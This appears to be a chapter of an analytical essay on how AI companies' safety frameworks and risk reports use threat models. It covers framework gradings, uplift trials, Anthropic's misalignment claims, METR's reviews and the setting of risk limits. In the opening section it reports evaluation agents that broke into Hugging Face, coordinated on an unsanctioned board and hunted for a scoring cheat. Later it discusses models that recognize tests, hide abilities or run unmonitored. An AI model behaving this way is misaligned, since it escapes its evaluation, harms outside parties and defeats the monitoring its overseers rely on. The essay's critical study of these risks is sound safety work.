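In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in their feedback, which supports the part about rewards in Cotra's fourth step. Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' intentions.

More recent evidence bears on several rows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, and Cotra shared their finding that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed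 to be learning how the scoring worked.

This fits the steps in which a model understands how people assess it and pursues reward in ways they didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence for the final step, because agents can try to learn their scoring rules without trying to take permanent control of anything. The incident also contradicts one row of the specification. Cotra simplified her story by confining Alex to Magma's servers until its release, but the OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. A tester who had copied that row without checking it would have looked for problems only after deployment.

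## Threat models in company safety frameworks and risk reports

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would keep their most capable models from causing a catastrophe. A company uses the threat models in its framework to choose which abilities to test for and which safeguards to build. These threat models can also have legal effects, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

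Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from particular models is low. A safety framework, by contrast, states in advance what the company will look for.

### What the frameworks specify

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Two researchers gave the first scores, two more checked them for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. They did the work at SaferAI, an organization specializing in AI risk management. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies graded, which came third.

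Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. On risk modelling, which covers how a danger would turn into harm, Meta scored highest at 41 percent, followed by xAI at 31 percent. The rest scored between 4 and 29 percent. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and no company had published a probability or severity for any of its risk models.

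These scores measure what a company has published, so a company gets a low score if it keeps excellent threat models private and a high one if it publishes a detailed scenario and then ignores it. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

The companies use the vocabulary differently. Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent and uses "threat modelling" to develop "threat scenarios" that could produce them. OpenAI mentions threat modelling as a way to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind reasons about threats to justify how securely it will store a model. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. The table compares the versions that Stelling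 and colleagues graded. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

| Framework | Actor | The AI's abilities | Steps to harm | Reasons for exclusions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | None in its first cyber scenario | Yes | In outline | General criteria only | The AI would "uniquely enable" the scenario |
| OpenAI | Little detail | Yes | None published | General criteria only | Yes, a few with numbers |
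| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "threat actor" | Yes | None published | Few | In words for misuse, illustrative for misalignment |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | People with "realistic access levels and resources" | Yes | None published | Some | In words |

All four describe what the AI can do in more detail than who might use it, whereas an attacker model in security has the opposite emphasis. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on tracking changes outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled. If criminals learn to use an existing model more effectively, the risk rises even if the model's capability scores stay the same.

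Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, for an unusual reason. It said that studies of these dangers were immature and "often lacking clear theoretical threat models". That is a fair criticism of the studies, but a missing threat model doesn't make the danger less likely, and may only mean that nobody has developed one.

### A misuse claim, from scenario to decision

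Meta's first cyber scenario shows how a threat model can lead to a decision. The outcome Meta wants to prevent is an automated attack on a company that follows the best security practices, such as keeping its software up to date. The AI breaks into the network, finds sensitive data, gains wider privileges and steals the data, perhaps to demand a ransom. It does this very quickly or for much less than a criminal service would charge.

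Meta then names an ability that would make the scenario possible, which is reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges as well as a professional. Participants in these challenges break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Testers can give the model these challenges and count how many it solves. Meta commits to stop developing the model if it would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta's safeguards can't reduce the risk enough.

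If the attack requires this ability, a poor result is evidence against every version of the attack, including ones Meta hasn't thought of. But a good result doesn't show that the model could attack a real company, where defenders may notice the attack.

Testers can measure the comparison with criminal services more directly. If such a break-in costs $50,000 on the black market and a tester with the model manages one for $10,000, the claim that the model doesn't enable cheap attacks is false. These figures are invented, and at $40,000 the parties would argue about what "significantly" cheaper means. They would also argue about the tester's skill, since an experienced hacker might need only a little help from the model, while a beginner might fail even with a lot. Meta could settle this by specifying the tester and the resources, for example a person with a year of programming experience, a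 $10,000 budget and two weeks.

The scenario doesn't specify an actor, so it could also describe an AI that attacks on its own initiative. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did roughly this, though nobody had to decide whether Hugging Face's defences met Meta's description. To test an agent like that, the tester would need to know what the agent could access rather than the beginner's budget.

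The word "uniquely" causes a different problem, because an unacceptable model could become acceptable when a competitor releases a similar one. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model uniquely enables the attack, and both companies can truthfully say so.

Threat models for biological weapons have a more definite human attacker. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the standard that, with stronger safeguards, people with realistic access and resources should very rarely get help from the company's generally available systems that makes them much more dangerous than other tools would. A company can test part of the claim that it meets such a standard with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with similar people who don't.

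In a hypothetical trial, 50 people without laboratory training attempt a harmless substitute task using only the internet, and five succeed. Another 50 attempt it with both the internet and the model, and 20 succeed. The success rate is 10 percent without the model and 40 percent with it, which would refute a claim that the model at most doubles the rate. The result applies to people like the participants. A trained biologist might gain less because she already knows the answers, or more because she knows what to ask.

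Few companies had set a numerical limit for the results of such a trial, so even an excellent trial could leave the decision to the company's judgement. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei says the company has very strong biological safeguards because it saw concerning results in uplift trials. He also says it has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

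According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. Most of the 133 million chats were presumably ordinary work, so the total is little evidence of how many people tried to misuse the model. But a security engineer would list contractors separately in a threat model, as a type of insider.

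Whether the lapse would refute a claim like the one in the 2025 policy depends on what "generally available" means. If the phrase excludes a system for contractors, the claim could remain true even if a contractor had obtained dangerous help. At least the dispute would concern a particular group of people and their access, both of which an auditor could determine.

### A misalignment claim, from pathways to a verdict

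Anthropic has changed how it uses "threat model" in its reports on misalignment. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) discussed "several sabotage-related threat models", each with a low risk. This matches Shah's usage, in which each way things could go wrong is a threat model. The April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) has a single threat model with "specific pathways" under it, which is closer to Christiano's usage.

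The definition in Anthropic's current policy looks like an attacker model in that it covers the AI's access and powers, though it leaves the AI's goals open. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, describes AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and "subterfuge". The actions of these systems could irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

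Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August applies this threat model mainly to Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its argument rests on eight claims, which in simplified form are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic hasn't discovered, is very unlikely.
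4. The expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from undiscovered pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low.

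The third claim matters a great deal because, if it is wrong, the sixth offers only moderate protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that undiscovered pervasive misalignment has a probability of 2 percent and that safeguards would fail to stop the resulting catastrophe 40 percent of the time. The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards would fail is then 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8 percent. If the probability of misalignment is 10 percent, that chance is 4 percent. For a catastrophe to occur, the model would also have to be able to cause one and try to do so.

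Anthropic supports the third claim with four others, about its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the training of the current models and its tests of them. It concludes from each that undiscovered misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". The combined conclusion is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence can't easily all be wrong for the same reason. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If current and earlier models behaved well whenever they recognized a test, Anthropic's tests and its experience with earlier models could both be misleading for that reason.

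The seventh claim addresses the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete. Anthropic deserves credit for making this a separate claim, because readers can then ask what supports it. The report gives it about two pages, compared with nine for the claim about hidden abilities. Two pages are unlikely to be enough, since nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem for decades without settling it.

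#### What the outside evaluators concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October 2026 and called their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

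Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

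So their agreement depended little on the list of pathways. If a model can't carry out a long, complicated plan without getting caught, it can't follow any pathway that requires such a plan, whether or not Anthropic has listed it. Like a limit on the attacker's powers in security, a limit on the AI's abilities rules out many attacks at once.

This kind of support has two weaknesses. A model may have abilities it doesn't show, which is why Anthropic begins with that claim. The support also gets weaker as models become more capable. If the safeguards and the alignment evidence don't improve at the same rate, a later report could contain the same pathways and the same eight claims but deserve much less confidence.

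The company can still use the pathways to decide which abilities to test and which activities to monitor. They can also reveal that a safeguard was missing. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This matters even if nothing went wrong, because a claim that monitoring would probably catch a dangerous action doesn't apply to agents that nobody was monitoring.

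Earlier in the year, METR had found a gap in one of Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered sabotage and, separately, the danger that AI would automate research. Reviewing the research section, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before it was fully automated. Blocking every route that began with full automation would not have prevented this. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

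METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but by May 2026 it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Similarly, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called several supporting claims weak but accepted the conclusion, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is decent evidence that the model would not do damage at the first opportunity, but much weaker evidence that it is not waiting for a later one.

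A risk can also be low after a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if Anthropic and METR can't agree on whether the models crossed the threshold, it isn't clear enough to trigger a decision on its own.

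### Risk modelling and safety cases

SaferAI's other paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), has terms that would separate these uses. It divides risk modelling into scenario building, which maps the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns each scenario a likelihood and a severity. It treats threat modelling as the part of risk modelling in which an adversary usually intends the harm.

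Under this usage, the data thief belongs in a threat model, and an agent that deletes a database by mistake belongs in the wider risk model. Anthropic's misalignment threat model would qualify only in part, since not every misaligned AI is an adversary. This usage also conflicts with Shah's, in which a "risk model" is only the second half of a failure story and doesn't have to include an estimate.

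Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modeling requires both scenarios and estimates. Someone who has only scenarios can't decide whether to spend a limited budget on the contractors or on the unmonitored agents, and no one can tell what an estimate refers to without a scenario. They make this complaint about most published AI risk estimates, which measure what a model can do. A model's abilities are a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model. The risk model's result should be in units such as deaths or dollars, with a probability attached.

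Scenarios also show which events depend on each other. Suppose a filter and the person who checks its work each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests. Both will miss the same request 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time if the same clever wording always fools both. An analyst who multiplies the two failure rates without asking why each safeguard fails could therefore underestimate the risk tenfold.

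The paper acknowledges that good numbers are scarce and accepts ratings or ranges where nothing better exists. It argues for making estimates anyway, because a company that releases a model has already judged its risk, and an explicit estimate lets others criticize that judgement. But a number based on guesswork can look more reliable than it is. Such estimates can also differ widely, as those from Carlsmith's reviewers did.

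Touzet and colleagues also studied five fields, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them combine estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. The coding agent could be covered by both. Ordinary software can keep it out of the customer database, whatever the agent does. But if the agent has permission to open the database and must recognize malicious text itself, its developer can only estimate how often it will fail. AI developers can't yet guarantee how the language model will behave, because nobody designed its internal workings step by step, so their guarantees have to come from the software and permissions around it.

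#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the risk could materialize, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. A systemic risk is roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The code covers loss of control as well as misuse, so companies can't model only human attackers.

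According to the code's glossary, people often use "threat modelling" and "systemic risk modelling" interchangeably, but the code uses the second term because the first has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. A company that has signed the code may still call its own document a threat model, but neither a description of an attacker nor a scenario without an estimate meets the code's requirements.

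#### How a safety case differs

A safety case starts with the conclusion it has to support, whereas risk modelling starts with the hazards and traces what they could lead to. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case doesn't replace risk modelling, because a safety case isn't meant to search for every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

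According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI typically use one of three arguments: the model lacks dangerous abilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic's eight claims draw on all three. METR mostly accepted the first, had doubts about the second because of the monitoring, and found the evidence for the third far from adequate.

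The three arguments need risk modelling to different degrees. A model that can't write working code won't sabotage software, so a safety case for it hardly needs a list of pathways. A safety case for a capable model with good safeguards needs a much better list, because a safeguard works only on the pathways it blocks. As models become more capable, companies will have to rely more on the arguments that most need a good list.

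### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Even after estimating a scenario's probability, a company needs a limit on acceptable risk to decide whether to release its model. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over setting that limit. In fields such as nuclear power, analysts measure a design against limits that society has already accepted. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague ones, and have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker limits. Their main concern is the military use of AI.

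A company can write a detailed story about a future catastrophe, show that its current model couldn't cause it, and call the model safe under its threat model. The story may be sincere and the test sound, but the company chose both the story and the limit. The threat model might omit less dramatic failures, such as a military system that identifies the wrong target.

Their criticism is stronger on limits than on stories, because the frameworks do leave the limits vague. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and none expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. If its analysts put the chance at one in 100,000 a year, the model would fail a limit of one in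 a million and easily pass a limit of one in a thousand. But taking existential risk seriously doesn't by itself lower any standard, since people who worry about it often want stricter limits than companies do.

Some limits also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. That reasoning is correct for each company separately, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

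A company can also remove a limit. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests.

Companies answer that they need room to adjust. According to Mowshowitz, a critic complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk, and Amodei then defended the changes in the company's 2026 policy as necessary flexibility. Google DeepMind explained that it set no acceptable level of misalignment risk because its thresholds for misalignment were exploratory. Stelling and colleagues grant that such discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

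Companies can more easily justify flexibility about safeguards than about limits on risk. A company should be free to replace a filter when it finds a better one, but a better filter doesn't make a limit on acceptable risk obsolete. OpenAI has shown that a company can state a measurable threshold even where no human attacker is involved. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is met when progress equivalent to the step from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. People could dispute what counts as an equivalent step, but they would know what to measure.

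Most claims about misalignment are harder to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She also doubts that good results on alignment tests mean much, since training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, and METR could say which ones it found convincing, but they are not standardized. An evaluator who wanted to refute the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe would first have to ask Anthropic what probability it meant.
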